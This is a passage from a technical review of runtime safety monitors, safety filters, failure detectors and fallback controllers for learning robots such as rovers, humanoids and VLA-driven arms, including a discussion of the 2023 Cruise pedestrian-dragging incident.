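2. The fallback controller proposes a plan that begins with this command and then brings the plant to safety.
3. The monitor simulates the plan. If the plan is permanently safe, it replaces the stored one. If it is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the monitor keeps the old plan.
4. The plant carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the monitor removes that command from storage.

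A plan is permanently safe if the plant stays within its limits while following the plan and then repeating its last command forever. For a car, the plan might be to pull over and stop. The first stored plan is safe, and in every later cycle the monitor either stores a new plan that it has checked or continues with the rest of the old one, which is still safe. The plant therefore always has a safe plan to follow, however bad the proposals from the agent and the fallback controller are.

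This matters for learning agents because the fallback can itself be a neural network, or any other controller that works well but is too complicated to verify. Engineers must instead trust the monitor's check and its model of the plant, and they need one safe plan to start with.

Mehmood and colleagues tested Black-Box Simplex on simulated F-16 aircraft that flew towards each other from the edge of a circle. The fallback used neural networks derived from an existing collision-avoidance system designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, these networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other. Black-Box Simplex, set to keep aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart, kept the three at least 1,602 feet apart. With fifteen aircraft, the closest approach was 1,500.5 feet. In another simulation, twelve robots crossed a circle, and the monitor rejected the proposed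 plan ten times. The robots stayed at least 1.724 units apart, above the required minimum of 1.7.

The narrow margins show that the monitor intervened little more than necessary, but they also leave almost no room for error in the model. In the aircraft tests, the simulation used for checking had the same physics as the simulated aircraft.

Computation could also become a problem. The flight model simulates one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. With fifteen aircraft simulated one after another, it would run at less than four times real time, so simulating a plan longer than about seven seconds would take more than the two seconds between decisions. Splitting the work across processor cores would help. An overrun would not endanger the aircraft, because they would continue on their stored plans, but the agent would have less control.

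### Filters that change the action

A takeover replaces the agent completely. A safety filter leaves it in control and changes its action only as much as safety requires. Many filters use a control barrier function, a function h(x) that is positive inside the region the filter protects, zero on its boundary and negative outside. Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, give the standard form. Suppose the state changes at the rate f₀(x) + g(x)a, where f₀ describes the plant's motion without a command and g the effect of the action a. In each cycle the filter finds the action that

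minimises ‖a − a_agent‖²

subject to ∇h(x) · [f₀(x) + g(x)a] + α(h(x)) ≥ 0,

where a must also be within the limits of the actuators. The first term of the constraint is the rate at which h changes. The function α increases with h and is zero when h is zero. The constraint therefore lets the plant approach the boundary quickly from far away, but more and more slowly as it gets close. An action that already satisfies the constraint passes through unchanged.

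For the rover, h can be the distance to the crate minus the braking distance, d − v²/2b. If α(h) = kh, the constraint limits the rover's acceleration to b(kh/v − 1). With k = 1 per second, braking at 2 metres per second squared and a speed of 2 metres per second, the limits are:

- 5 metres from the crate, the agent can accelerate at the full 2 metres per second squared.
- At 3 metres it can hold its speed but not accelerate.
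- At 2 metres it must brake at 1 metre per second squared.
- At 1 metre it must brake at the full 2 metres per second squared.

These figures leave out the 0.3-second delay, which would require a larger margin in h.

The filtered rover slows down gradually and can keep steering around the crate, whereas a full takeover would stop it. This is an advantage for a robot that works in tight spaces. But Jäger and colleagues list several difficulties. Finding a valid h for a nonlinear plant with limited actuators is still an open problem. Near the boundary, small changes in the state can switch the constraint on and off, so the command chatters and wears out the actuators. With several constraints or weak actuators, there may be no action that satisfies every constraint, so the solver finds no solution.

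A full takeover also removes the agent from control so that engineers can restore its software. If a bad update makes the rover drive in circles, a filter can keep it away from the crates for hours, but the faulty agent remains in charge. An agent that trains behind a filter may also come to depend on it. It therefore seems sensible to use a filter for small corrections and a takeover when the filter finds no safe action or has to correct the agent constantly.

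A less attractive compromise is to mix the two controllers' commands, giving the fallback more weight as the plant approaches the boundary. Jäger and colleagues note that the commands can cancel each other out. If the agent steers left round a crate and the fallback steers right, an equal mixture drives the vehicle straight at it.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, built a filter that still outputs an action when none is safe. One neural network, trained in simulation, predicts the worst harm that will follow an action. Another corrects the agent's action, and its training penalises both large corrections and predicted harm. Because the penalty on harm is much larger, the filter chooses roughly the least harmful action when it cannot avoid all harm. When it runs, the filter needs no formula for h and no model of the plant.

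The filter was tested on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, which had to keep out of areas that represented people. In 4,096 walks, the robot stayed out 99.95% of the time with the filter and 80.37% without it. When the robot was pushed at the start, the figures fell to 85.45% and 21.53%. Under a strong push, the robot could give up its balance and fall away from the person, which counted as safe.

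A much simpler barrier filter, which assumed that the robot's body moves exactly as commanded, achieved 84.52% in the push test. The difference from FAITH's result is small enough to be due to chance. FAITH's main advantage was in the walking test, where it was as safe as the safest barrier filters and followed the commanded walk more closely. Zhang and colleagues give no formal guarantee and no safety statistics from their demonstrations on a real robot.

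### Learning a humanoid's recoverable region

No simple braking formula shows whether a stumbling humanoid can regain its balance. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, trained a neural network to predict it. The fallback is a fixed balancing policy for the G1, and the question is whether this policy can bring the robot to a still, upright posture within 3 seconds. Let g(x) be a score that is zero or negative when the robot is upright and still, and positive otherwise. The network estimates

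V(x) = the expected value of the lowest g reached in the next 3 seconds, if the balancing policy takes over at x.

A low V means the robot will probably recover. The monitor also estimates its uncertainty from the difference between the outputs of two networks trained on the same data. This difference tends to be larger for states unlike those in the data. The balancing policy takes over if V rises above −0.2 or the uncertainty rises above 0.2, so the monitor treats unfamiliar states as unrecoverable.

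Collecting the right training data was the hard part, because placing a simulated humanoid in random postures often pushes its feet through the floor, which corrupts the simulation. Feng and colleagues instead trained a second policy to drive the robot into unfamiliar but possibly recoverable states, then ran the balancing policy from there to see whether it recovered. Over 30 rounds, which took about six hours, the share of recoverable states that the network correctly identified after strong pushes rose from 67% to 89%. About 94% of the states it classed as recoverable were.

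The monitor then supervised two walking policies in simulation, one healthy and one degraded by severe sensor noise and blackouts. In each of 4,096 trials per setting, the robot received a push of random length up to a maximum. The table shows the percentage of trials with a fall or a takeover.

| Longest push | Healthy: falls without monitor | Healthy: falls with monitor | Healthy: takeovers | Degraded: falls without monitor | Degraded: falls with monitor | Degraded: takeovers |
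|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35.0 | 10.6 | 93.3 |
| 0.10 s | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 37.7 | 11.7 | 93.8 |
| 0.20 s | 5.9 | 4.6 | 13.0 | 43.6 | 16.0 | 94.1 |
| 0.30 s | 12.2 | 8.9 | 20.2 | 47.8 | 20.8 | 94.8 |

The monitor never interrupted a healthy walker that nobody pushed, which is a good result for a learned monitor. But its benefit to the healthy walker was modest, preventing about a quarter of the falls with the longest pushes. Feng and colleagues report that it predicted every fall in advance, so the remaining falls happened even though the balancing policy had taken over. About 44% of takeovers ended in a fall. A hard push can carry the robot out of the recoverable region before any controller can respond, and a takeover rule that considers only the agent's next action does not account for this.

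The monitor helped the degraded walker much more, but it took over in more than nine out of ten trials, even when the walker wasn't pushed. It would be useful to developers who want to try an unfinished policy without breaking an expensive robot, but it does not make that policy fit for work.

With the longest pushes, the robot's torso hit the ground an average of 0.58 seconds after a confident prediction of a fall (V of at least 0.9). Feng and colleagues suggest that this leaves time for a controller to make the fall less harmful, but they did not test one.

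The hardware evidence is limited to pictures and a video of the monitor running on a real G1 without further training. Feng and colleagues give no counts of falls, takeovers or false alarms. They expect a real robot to fall less often than the simulated one if its physics lies within the range they simulated. The outputs are also uncalibrated, so a given V does not correspond to a known risk. Because V is an average over random friction, body mass and sensor noise, it cannot support the kind of guarantee that a verified Simplex design offers, though a worst-case calculation would have left an impractically small region.

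### When the model is wrong

Every method above depends on a prediction of how the plant will respond, whether it comes from a formula, a simulation or a network trained in simulation. If the rover's brakes are 10% weaker than the model assumes, the takeover distance grows from 2.38 to 2.57 metres. A precomputed region can allow for such an error if engineers assume the weakest plausible brakes when they compute it, but takeovers then happen earlier.

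A monitor that simulates the fallback has the same weakness. It repeats the simulation from fresh measurements in each cycle, which corrects small errors in the agent's driving. But it has no measurement of how well the brakes work until the rover brakes, and by then it may be too late. Phan and colleagues left differences between the physical system and its model to future work.

Black-Box Simplex can account for model error by adding a range of possible disturbances to each simulated step. Mehmood and colleagues tried this with seven robots, and the check took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop, which is fast enough to be practical, at least for simple robots with linear dynamics. This timing does not indicate how often the monitor would reject the agent's commands once it accounted for disturbances.

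A barrier filter's tolerance for model error depends heavily on α. Suppose that the rover approaches the crate at a steady 2 metres per second on the slippery floor, where it can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, but the filter's model still uses 2. With k = 1, the more cautious setting, the filter begins to slow the rover 3 metres from the crate, and the rover stops in time. With k = 2, the filter does not begin to slow it until it is 2 metres away. The rover could stop in that distance only by braking as hard as the floor allows from the start, but the filter brakes gently at first, so the rover hits the crate.

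### When the state estimate is wrong

A rover that underestimates its speed by 10% will calculate a takeover distance of 2.07 metres when it needs 2.38, and will hit the crate at about 1.1 metres per second. This error affects every method, because they all start from the measured state.

If the error has a known limit, a monitor can require that every state within that limit be recoverable. Mehmood and colleagues did this for their seven robots in about 1.5 milliseconds. But a stored plan does not correct itself as the system moves. An error of 0.1 units per second in a robot's speed adds 0.3 units to its position error after 3 seconds, and the position error keeps growing for as long as the robot follows the plan.

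Rober and colleagues compare two ways to make barrier filters robust. The first applies the constraint to the estimated state and tightens it with a safety term. These filters tend to allow collisions as the estimation error grows. The second looks for one action that is safe for every state the plant could be in. If a pillar might be slightly to the left or right of the robot's path, steering either way is unsafe for one of those positions, and the robot may find no way past. With the first method, a large safety term can also make the command swing sharply in response to tiny changes in the estimate, according to *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025).

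Rober and colleagues propose a compromise that assumes the worst case only for the part of the constraint that does not depend on the action. A second version replaces this calculation with a neural network, which is faster and less cautious but has no guarantee. They tested the learned version on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, which crossed a field of obstacles despite errors in its position estimate that led to collisions with a standard filter. Their analysis assumes a known limit on the estimation error, but if a robot tracks its position by adding up its own movements, the error can exceed any fixed limit if the robot travels far enough.

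The humanoid monitor can have the same problem. On the real G1, a small neural network estimates the body's height and velocity from the robot's internal sensors. If that estimate is wrong but resembles the monitor's training data, the monitor can make a wrong prediction with low uncertainty.

### When the plant has changed

The slippery floor is harder to handle than a measurement error, because the distance and speed can be right while the threshold is wrong. If the floor is known to be slippery, the rover's monitor can take over at 4.07 metres instead of 2.38. The regions that Jäger and colleagues assemble at run time could support this kind of change, but only for conditions that engineers analysed beforehand and that the robot can detect. The proofs that Maderbacher and colleagues run during operation don't solve the problem, because they use the original model of the plant. If that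 model is outdated, a new proof could enlarge the region when it should shrink.

The humanoid monitor's uncertainty threshold may also miss this kind of change. Feng and colleagues observe that a slipping foot and a firm step can look almost identical at the moment of contact but lead to completely different outcomes. The monitor does not receive the floor's friction as an input, so a slippery floor may not look unfamiliar to it.

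One proposal is to keep several models and track which one fits. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) describes a car that passes from dry asphalt to a slippery patch. As the dry-road model's errors grow, the system shifts to a low-friction model, and it can request a takeover while it is unclear which model applies. The paper presents this sequence as a hypothesis. Alarms that need no model of the physical system could also give a warning, but the fallback controller would still have to brake on the same slippery surface as the agent.

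The rover's remaining protection is to drive more slowly before it has information about the floor. If its scanner can detect a crate only within 2.38 metres, a speed limit of 1.3 metres per second lets the rover stop in time, even with half its normal braking and the same 0.3-second delay.

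## Detecting failures without a reliable model of the machine

A rover's stopping distance determines the last moment at which braking still helps, but there is no similar formula for a robot arm lifting a glass. Whether the glass stays in the gripper depends on friction, the exact points of contact and the weight of the glass, none of which the robot measures well. For most handling tasks, engineers therefore cannot compute a recoverable region. They can instead build a detector that scores each moment of an attempt and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The score should be higher when the attempt is more likely to fail.

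Many recent detectors monitor vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A VLA usually plans a short series of actions, carries out the first few and then plans again. VLAs need monitoring because, according to *SAFE* (2025), they succeed 80 to 90% of the time on tasks they trained on but only 30 to 60% of the time on new ones.

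### What a detector can measure

One signal is the gap between the sensor readings that a network expects and those that arrive. Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026), in *RAPT*, trained such a network on simulated runs of the Unitree G1 humanoid. Fifty times a second, it compresses the robot's recent joint and body measurements and reconstructs the current ones from the compressed version. For each of about 140 measurements it outputs an expected value μ and a variance σ². If the actual reading is o, the score is, apart from a constant,

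½[(o − μ)²/σ² + log σ²].

An error therefore counts more in a measurement that is normally predictable. If a joint is off by 0.1 radians, the first term is 12.5 when σ is 0.02 but only 0.125 when σ is 0.2.

A detector can also measure how far the current situation is from earlier ones. If it stores only successful runs, it flags anything unfamiliar. This suits a factory robot that repeats one task, but it works less well for a general-purpose robot, because a cup with a new shape is unfamiliar but isn't a failure. Detectors can reduce this problem by also storing failed runs and subtracting the distance to the nearest failures from the distance to the nearest successes.

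The SAFE detector uses the activations in the last layer of the vision-language-action (VLA) policy. A small network, trained on successful and failed runs, turns these activations into a failure score. The activations can contain signs of a failure that the policy does nothing to correct. In one simulated run, the robot dropped a pot, and the activations moved into a region that they also occupied during failures at other tasks. On a real robot with a more varied set of tasks, the activations from successful and failed runs were less clearly separated.

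Some detectors sample several plans from the policy for the same observation and measure how much they differ. Comparing the overlapping parts of consecutive plans takes less computation. Large differences are a reasonable sign of uncertainty, but a policy can also produce similar plans that are all wrong. Sampling several plans is also slow. *SAFE* reports that generating ten plans instead of one took 1.5 times as long with the VLA π0 and 2.2 times as long with a related model, π0-FAST.

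Finally, a detector can assess a plan before the robot carries it out by using a world model, a network trained to predict what the cameras will show after a given series of actions. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses one because a single image is often ambiguous. An object on a table is normal before a grasp, a sign of a missed grasp after the arm has lifted, and correct again once the robot has put it down. Foresight scores the sequence of predicted images in compressed form. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) scores both the current image and the predicted one, and raises an alarm if either score is too high.

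### Which signals depend on the agent's own network

| Signal | What the detector needs from the agent | What an update to the agent's weights can change |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error on joint sensors | Nothing, or only its commands | Which movements are normal |
| Distance from earlier runs | Nothing if it compares sensor data, activations if it compares those | Which situations are normal and, with activations, what a distance means |
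| Internal features | Activations | What the score means |
| Disagreement among plans | Several plans for one observation | How much the plans vary, whatever their quality |
| Predicted futures | The planned actions | Which plans are normal |

Internal features and disagreement both come from the network the monitor is supposed to check, so one bad update can make the policy and the detector fail together (a common-cause failure). A gap in the agent's training data can have the same effect. If the network's activations are the same for a glass door and an open doorway, a detector that reads those activations cannot tell them apart either.

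Using the agent's internal features for detection still has practical advantages. The SAFE detector adds less than a millisecond to each decision and needs no sensors of its own, so it makes sense as an additional alarm alongside a monitor that would still work after a bad update. Foresight and ReAP don't use the agent's activations, but they receive the planned actions from the agent and use the robot's cameras, so a dirty lens could cause errors in both the policy and the detector.

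### Setting the threshold with successful runs

Most of these detectors set their thresholds by conformal prediction, which relies on ranking. Suppose an engineer will accept false alarms in 5% of successful runs. The simplest procedure has four steps:

1. Collect 99 successful runs that played no part in training the detector.
2. Record the highest score in each run.
3. Sort the 99 peak scores from smallest to largest.
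4. Use the 95th smallest as the threshold.

A new successful run adds a 100th peak. If nothing systematic distinguishes this run from the other 99, its peak is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The peak exceeds the threshold only if it is among the five highest, so the probability of a false alarm is 5%. With n calibration runs and a target rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest peak, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The argument works for any distribution of scores, but it requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration runs and the new run are statistically interchangeable.

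A rate of 5% per run means about 10 false alarms in 200 successful runs. If each run takes a minute, the robot stops unnecessarily about once every 20 minutes. The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 99 runs the engineer might have collected. For any one set, the true rate is usually between 2% and 10%, or 4 to 20 false alarms in 200 successful runs.

Scores often rise during a run even when all goes well, so SAFE and Foresight use a threshold that changes with time. Let μ_t be the average score of successful runs at time t and σ_t a measure of their spread. For each calibration run i, the engineer computes

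R_i = the largest value of (s_t − μ_t)/σ_t during the run,

where s_t is the score. Ranking the R_i as before gives a value q, and the threshold is δ_t = μ_t + qσ_t. The ranking argument is exact only if μ_t and σ_t come from other runs. Zhang and colleagues describe estimating them for Foresight from the calibration runs themselves, which makes the guarantee approximate.

This procedure doesn't guarantee that the detector catches failures. A detector that produced random scores would still meet the 5% false-alarm target, but it would catch only 5% of failures. A larger share of alarms are also false as the agent improves. If a detector catches 80% of failures and the agent fails in 200 of 1,000 runs, there will be 160 correct alarms and 40 false ones. If training cuts the failures to 20, there will be 16 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so about three quarters of the alarms will be false.

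### Accuracy on whole runs

ROC-AUC is the usual measure of a score before anyone chooses a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher peak score than a randomly chosen successful one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

*SAFE* tested its detector with three VLAs: OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST. On simulated tasks new to the detector, the better of its two versions averaged 0.78. The best alternative, a distance measure based on the same activations, averaged 0.74. Using disagreement among ten sampled plans to detect failures scored about 0.71, and using the probabilities that the VLA assigned to its own outputs scored at most 0.62. On a real Franka arm with 13 tasks, the detector scored 0.87 on tasks from its training set but only 0.64 on new ones, which means it ranked more than a third of the pairs of failed and successful runs incorrectly.

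SAFE set its thresholds using familiar tasks. On three of the five benchmarks, its false-alarm rate on new tasks also exceeded the requested rate, even though the policy's weights had not changed.

A failure detector can score well on familiar tasks just by knowing how often the robot fails at each one. Zhang and colleagues list how often π0-FAST succeeded at each of ten tasks in the simulated benchmark LIBERO-Long. It put cream cheese and butter in a basket in all 50 attempts, but put two moka pots on a stove only once in 50. On these counts, a detector that ignored the robot's behavior and output only each task's failure rate would have a ROC-AUC of 0.86. Foresight scored 0.89 and a version of SAFE 0.91, so these results are weak evidence that either detector notices mistakes as they happen.

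A better test is BEHAVIOR-1K, a set of simulated household tasks that take more than 8,000 steps on average. Each task contributed 50 successes and 50 failures, so knowing the task doesn't help predict the outcome. Foresight scored 0.76 and the better version of SAFE scored 0.72. With alarm thresholds set, Foresight's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes without an alarm) was 0.78, against 0.64 for SAFE. But Zhang and colleagues chose each detector's false-alarm target to maximise this figure, and Foresight's target was 20%, high enough to interrupt many successful runs. On real robot arms with four different policies, Foresight's ROC-AUC ranged from 0.79 to 0.93.

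In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) studied how well the SAFE detector works when the surroundings differ from those in the calibration runs. They added runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions to SAFE's training and calibration data, then tested it on scenes with larger changes, such as new objects, clutter and different lighting. The table shows F1 scores averaged over nine false-alarm targets. F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

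| Setting | Alarm on every run | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real robot | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in every setting, but with π0 on the real robot, both had lower F1 scores than a detector that raises an alarm on every run. Such a detector gets a high F1 score when most runs fail, though nobody would use it. The real-robot results are still poor, and I would not expect a fallback controller to be safe with either detector as its only trigger.

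### How early the alarm comes

An alarm helps only if the fallback still has time to act. It must come no later than t_h − τ − T, where t_h is the time at which harm would occur, τ is the takeover delay and T is the time the fallback needs to make the plant safe. The rover at 2 metres per second needs 1.6 seconds of warning, 0.3 for the delay and 1.3 for braking. An arm lowering a glass gently to the table may need several seconds. A glass that has already slipped from a height of one metre lands in less than half a second, too soon for any fallback to catch it.

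The interval between checks uses up some of this time. Foresight runs once per plan. In one of its real-robot tests, the policy carried out 100 steps of each plan, so the detector made 12 checks in about 1,150 steps. At 50 steps per second, for example, a failure that began just after a check would go unchecked for two seconds, longer than the rover's stopping procedure.

With π0-FAST in simulation, the SAFE detector flagged 40% of the failures after the first step. Little can have gone wrong by then, so these alarms predict failure from the scene and the instruction. They could help a robot decline a task, but they don't indicate when to take over during one.

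*SAFE* also compared its alarms with the moments at which human annotators would have intervened, and many of the alarms came earlier. This comparison somewhat favors the detector because the annotators marked some failures late. They waited a few seconds or several attempts when a robot froze or kept missing an object, and marked the failure at the end of a run that looked plausible but ran out of time.

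*FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) traces poorly timed alarms to the training labels. SAFE labels every moment of a failed run as a failure, including the normal movements before anything went wrong, so its alarms can come too early or too late. Ma and colleagues went through runs frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly departed from its task. To save labour, FailureSpot first trains on rough labels computed from properties of the planned actions, such as their size and how inconsistent consecutive plans are. People then label only the runs for which the detector's predictions are least certain.

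They report better timing and accuracy for three VLAs, all in simulation. The rough labels come from a weighted sum, which cannot easily give a high score both to a frozen robot, whose actions are very small, and to one that flails. The human labels have to correct this.

Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, train a failure detector without frame-by-frame labels. They train it so that its highest score in a failed run exceeds its highest score in a successful one, and so that scores within a failed run stay higher after their sharpest rise than before it. The detector's alarms came close to the onset of failure that people had marked. An alarm at the onset is early enough for a missed grasp, because the arm can stop and try again, but too late for a dropped glass.

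Detectors that raise alarms earlier can be less accurate. Liu and colleagues measured the time of the first alarm as a fraction of the run, counting a missed failure as 1. With π0 in simulation, the earliest detector they tested raised its alarm at 0.16 on average, but its balanced accuracy was 0.53, barely better than chance. With OpenVLA, the detector FIPER had the best balanced accuracy, 0.81, but its average alarm time was also 0.81. ReAP was slightly less accurate, at 0.77, but raised its alarm much earlier, at 0.33. ReAP would be the better choice for a plant that can do damage halfway through a task.

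Even these figures do not measure how many seconds before harm the alarm comes. An alarm at 0.4 of a 20-second run comes after 8 seconds. If the glass slips after 7 seconds, the alarm is one second too late, even though it is 12 seconds early by the metric.

### RAPT on a real humanoid

Munn and colleagues designed RAPT to be fast because a stumbling humanoid leaves very little time to react. Each check takes about 1.6 milliseconds, and the robot supplies new readings every 20 milliseconds. An alarm can trigger a stop, a controlled fall or a recovery movement.

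RAPT learns from simulation, where friction, sensor noise and delays differ from those of the real robot, so it needs a short calibration on hardware. Munn and colleagues used three one-minute runs. After calibration, RAPT raises an alarm if the score of any single measurement exceeds its calibration maximum by five standard deviations, or if the average score exceeds its own calibration maximum by three standard deviations. A separate check raises an alarm when a reading leaves its normal range, which is widened by 20% on hardware. These rules are practical, but they lack the ranking guarantee of a conformal threshold.

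On a real G1, RAPT with the range check caught 56 of 63 abnormal runs, while the best competing detectors caught 18. Its only false alarm in 15 normal runs came during a deliberately difficult ten-minute run. RAPT also revealed that the wrist controllers were badly tuned, which nobody had noticed.

The detection rate is impressive, but 15 normal runs are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. One false alarm in 15 runs is compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 32%. In simulation, Munn and colleagues compared detectors at a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per run. Confirming a rate that low on hardware would take about 600 normal runs without a false alarm. The tests also covered only one type of humanoid over short periods.

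RAPT detects abnormal movement, not failure itself. It may raise an alarm when a robot safely carries an unusually heavy box, and it may miss the mistake when a robot smoothly places a cup on the wrong shelf.

### What learning does to calibration

SAFE, SAFECAST and RAPT all monitored policies whose weights stayed fixed. The threshold assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs. Once a learning agent's parameters change, its new runs come from a different policy than the calibration runs did, so the assumption fails and the 5% guarantee no longer holds.

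Suppose that the peak scores of successful runs follow a normal distribution and that the threshold sits at its 95th percentile. If an update raises all scores by one standard deviation, false alarms rise from 5% to 26% of successful runs, which operators will notice quickly. If the update instead lowers all scores by the same amount, false alarms almost disappear, which looks like an improvement. But if failed runs used to score three standard deviations above successful ones on average, the share of failures caught drops from 91% to 64%, and operators might not discover this until something breaks.

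Detectors that read the agent's activations are the most vulnerable to an update, because it changes the numbers they were trained to interpret. Detectors outside the agent can fail too. Zhang and colleagues trained Foresight on runs of one policy and tested it on another. A detector trained on the VLA π0.5 worked well on a simpler policy called ACT, with a ROC-AUC of 0.94, but one trained on ACT scored only 0.56 on π0.5, close to chance.

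They suggest that π0.5 sometimes recovers from mistakes in ways that ACT does not. Told to pick up a toy lion and then a banana, it may miss the lion, take the banana and go back for the lion. A detector developed only on ACT data may treat this as a failure. Swapping one policy for another is a bigger change than most updates, so 0.56 is probably too pessimistic for a typical update. But an agent that learns to recover from its mistakes could still set off more alarms because of that improvement.

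Calibration can also expire without an update, through the wear and sensor drift that Nguyen and colleagues describe.

### Keeping the threshold valid

The most direct remedy is to recalibrate after every update. The SAFE detector trains in under a minute, but collecting the runs needed for calibration takes much longer. If an attempt takes a minute and half of them succeed, collecting 99 successes takes more than three hours, during which the robot operates without a valid threshold. That is feasible for an agent that updates once a month but impossible for one that updates every few seconds.

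A 5% false-alarm target requires at least 19 successful runs. With exactly 19, the threshold is the highest peak, and the true false-alarm rate has about a one-in-seven chance of exceeding 10%. RAPT needs only three one-minute runs but offers no comparable guarantee.

Recalibration can also hide a fault. If the updated agent grips every glass a little too hard but none breaks during calibration, the new threshold will allow the excessive force. Regularly replacing the oldest calibration runs with the newest ones can cause a similar problem, because the threshold can rise as the agent slowly deteriorates.

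A second remedy is to check the old threshold on runs of the new policy that neither the agent nor the detector trains on. If the target false-alarm rate is 5%, a dozen or more alarms in 100 successful runs suggest that the threshold no longer fits. Engineers can include this test in their checks before releasing a new policy. But to measure how often the detector misses failures, they need failed runs of the new policy, which they may have to produce in simulation or with objects that can safely be dropped.

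They can also collect more varied calibration data in advance, as Rajaprakash and colleagues did by including clutter and reworded instructions. For a learning agent, it would make sense to add runs from several past versions of the policy. This covers only changes that resemble those in the data, and a threshold loose enough to accept every version will miss more of each version's failures than one set for that version alone.

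The remaining option is to rely more on signals from the plant whose meaning does not depend on the policy. If the gripper has closed completely, it is not holding a glass, whichever weights the policy uses. A limit on grip force protects the glass equally well before and after an update. Such checks need no recalibration when the agent learns, although their sensors still drift. However, they cover only failures that someone anticipated, and they often detect them late. By the time the gripper has closed completely, it may already have dropped the glass.

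## Bringing the machine to a safe state and handing control back

A timely alarm helps only if the fallback controller's response suits the plant. Braking to a stop is safe for a rover in a corridor but not for an aircraft, which needs speed to stay in the air. Most fallbacks do one of five things: cut the power, stop the machine, hold its position or output, retreat to an earlier pose, or run a recovery policy. A recovery policy is a controller, often a learned one, that steers the plant back to a normal operating state from many starting points. The table lists, for each fallback, one plant it suits and one it can harm.

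| Fallback | A plant it suits | A plant it can harm |
|---|---|---|
| Cut power | An arm with brakes that clamp its joints when the current stops | A balancing humanoid, which falls over |
| Stop under control | A rover in a corridor | A car on a railway crossing |
| Hold position or output | An arm carrying a full glass | An arm that has pinned someone's hand to a table |
| Retreat to an earlier pose | An arm that has jammed a plug against a socket | An arm with a person now standing behind it |
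| Run a recovery policy | A four-legged robot that stumbles in an open field | A humanoid that steps sideways to keep its balance and lands on someone's foot |

Cutting the power needs the least working equipment, since an emergency-stop button can do it without software. But the machine keeps the energy it already has, so a rover coasts on, a raised load comes down, and a magnetic crane drops the steel it is carrying. IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, therefore defines three kinds of stop. Category 0 removes power immediately, category 1 brakes the machine to a standstill and then removes power, and category 2 brakes it and leaves the power on.

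Holding can mean holding a position or holding an output. A controller that holds a position pushes back if something disturbs the arm. An actuator that holds its last output, as during a computer restart, only repeats an old command, which may no longer suit the plant. For example, keeping a cooling valve 10% open may be right while a reactor is cool but dangerous ten minutes later, when the reactor has heated up.

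Cutting power, stopping, or holding contains the plant but doesn't restore any earlier state. A retreat restores only part of the earlier state, the robot's own pose. A recovery policy returns the machine to a normal state, such as standing upright, but usually in a different place.

### A fallback chosen on a wrong diagnosis

Many machines have several fallbacks and need a way to choose between them. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

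Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and published its report in January 2024, together with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. According to Exponent, the software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car moved out of traffic instead of staying where it was. The woman's legs remained in view of one of the car's cameras, but the software did not keep track of her. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known of the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

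Pulling over is a sensible fallback for a car with a flat tyre, and the car performed the manoeuvre roughly as its designers intended. The error was in the diagnosis, which came from the same driving software that had lost track of the pedestrian. Even a simple, well-tested fallback controller can do harm if an unreliable component decides when to use it.

The choice between moving the car and staying put can be made by comparing expected harms. Let p be the chance that someone is under the car, H the harm of moving in that case, and B the harm of blocking the lane. Moving is better only if p × H is less than B. If H is a thousand times B, the probability that nobody is there must exceed 99.9%, which is hard to establish with sensors that have just been through a crash. On a railway crossing, B is much larger and moving may be right. On an ordinary street, it seems best to stay put after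 any contact until a separate sensor or a remote operator has ruled out a trapped person.

### Returning a robot to an earlier pose

A retreat is the closest a robot can come to physical rollback, but it restores only part of the plant's state. The motors control some of that state directly, such as the angles of an arm's joints. They can change the rest, such as the positions of objects on a table, only through contact. If an arm pushes a puck 10 centimetres and then exactly reverses its movement, the joints return to their earlier angles but the puck stays where it is, because an open hand can push the puck but not pull it.

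To bring the puck back, the robot has to do something new, such as reaching around it and pushing from the other side. The robot may also be able to pick up a glass that has fallen over, but it can't mend a broken one.

Rollback is easier in a simulator, which can restore the objects as well as the robot arm, and some published results depend on this. *EWAM* (Zhou and Miao, 2026) adds four small trainable networks to a frozen robot policy. One of them scores how abnormal the current situation is. At a score of 0.7 or more, the system restores the nearest stable checkpoint of the simulator and plans again from there. If a block has fallen off a stack, restoring the checkpoint puts it back.

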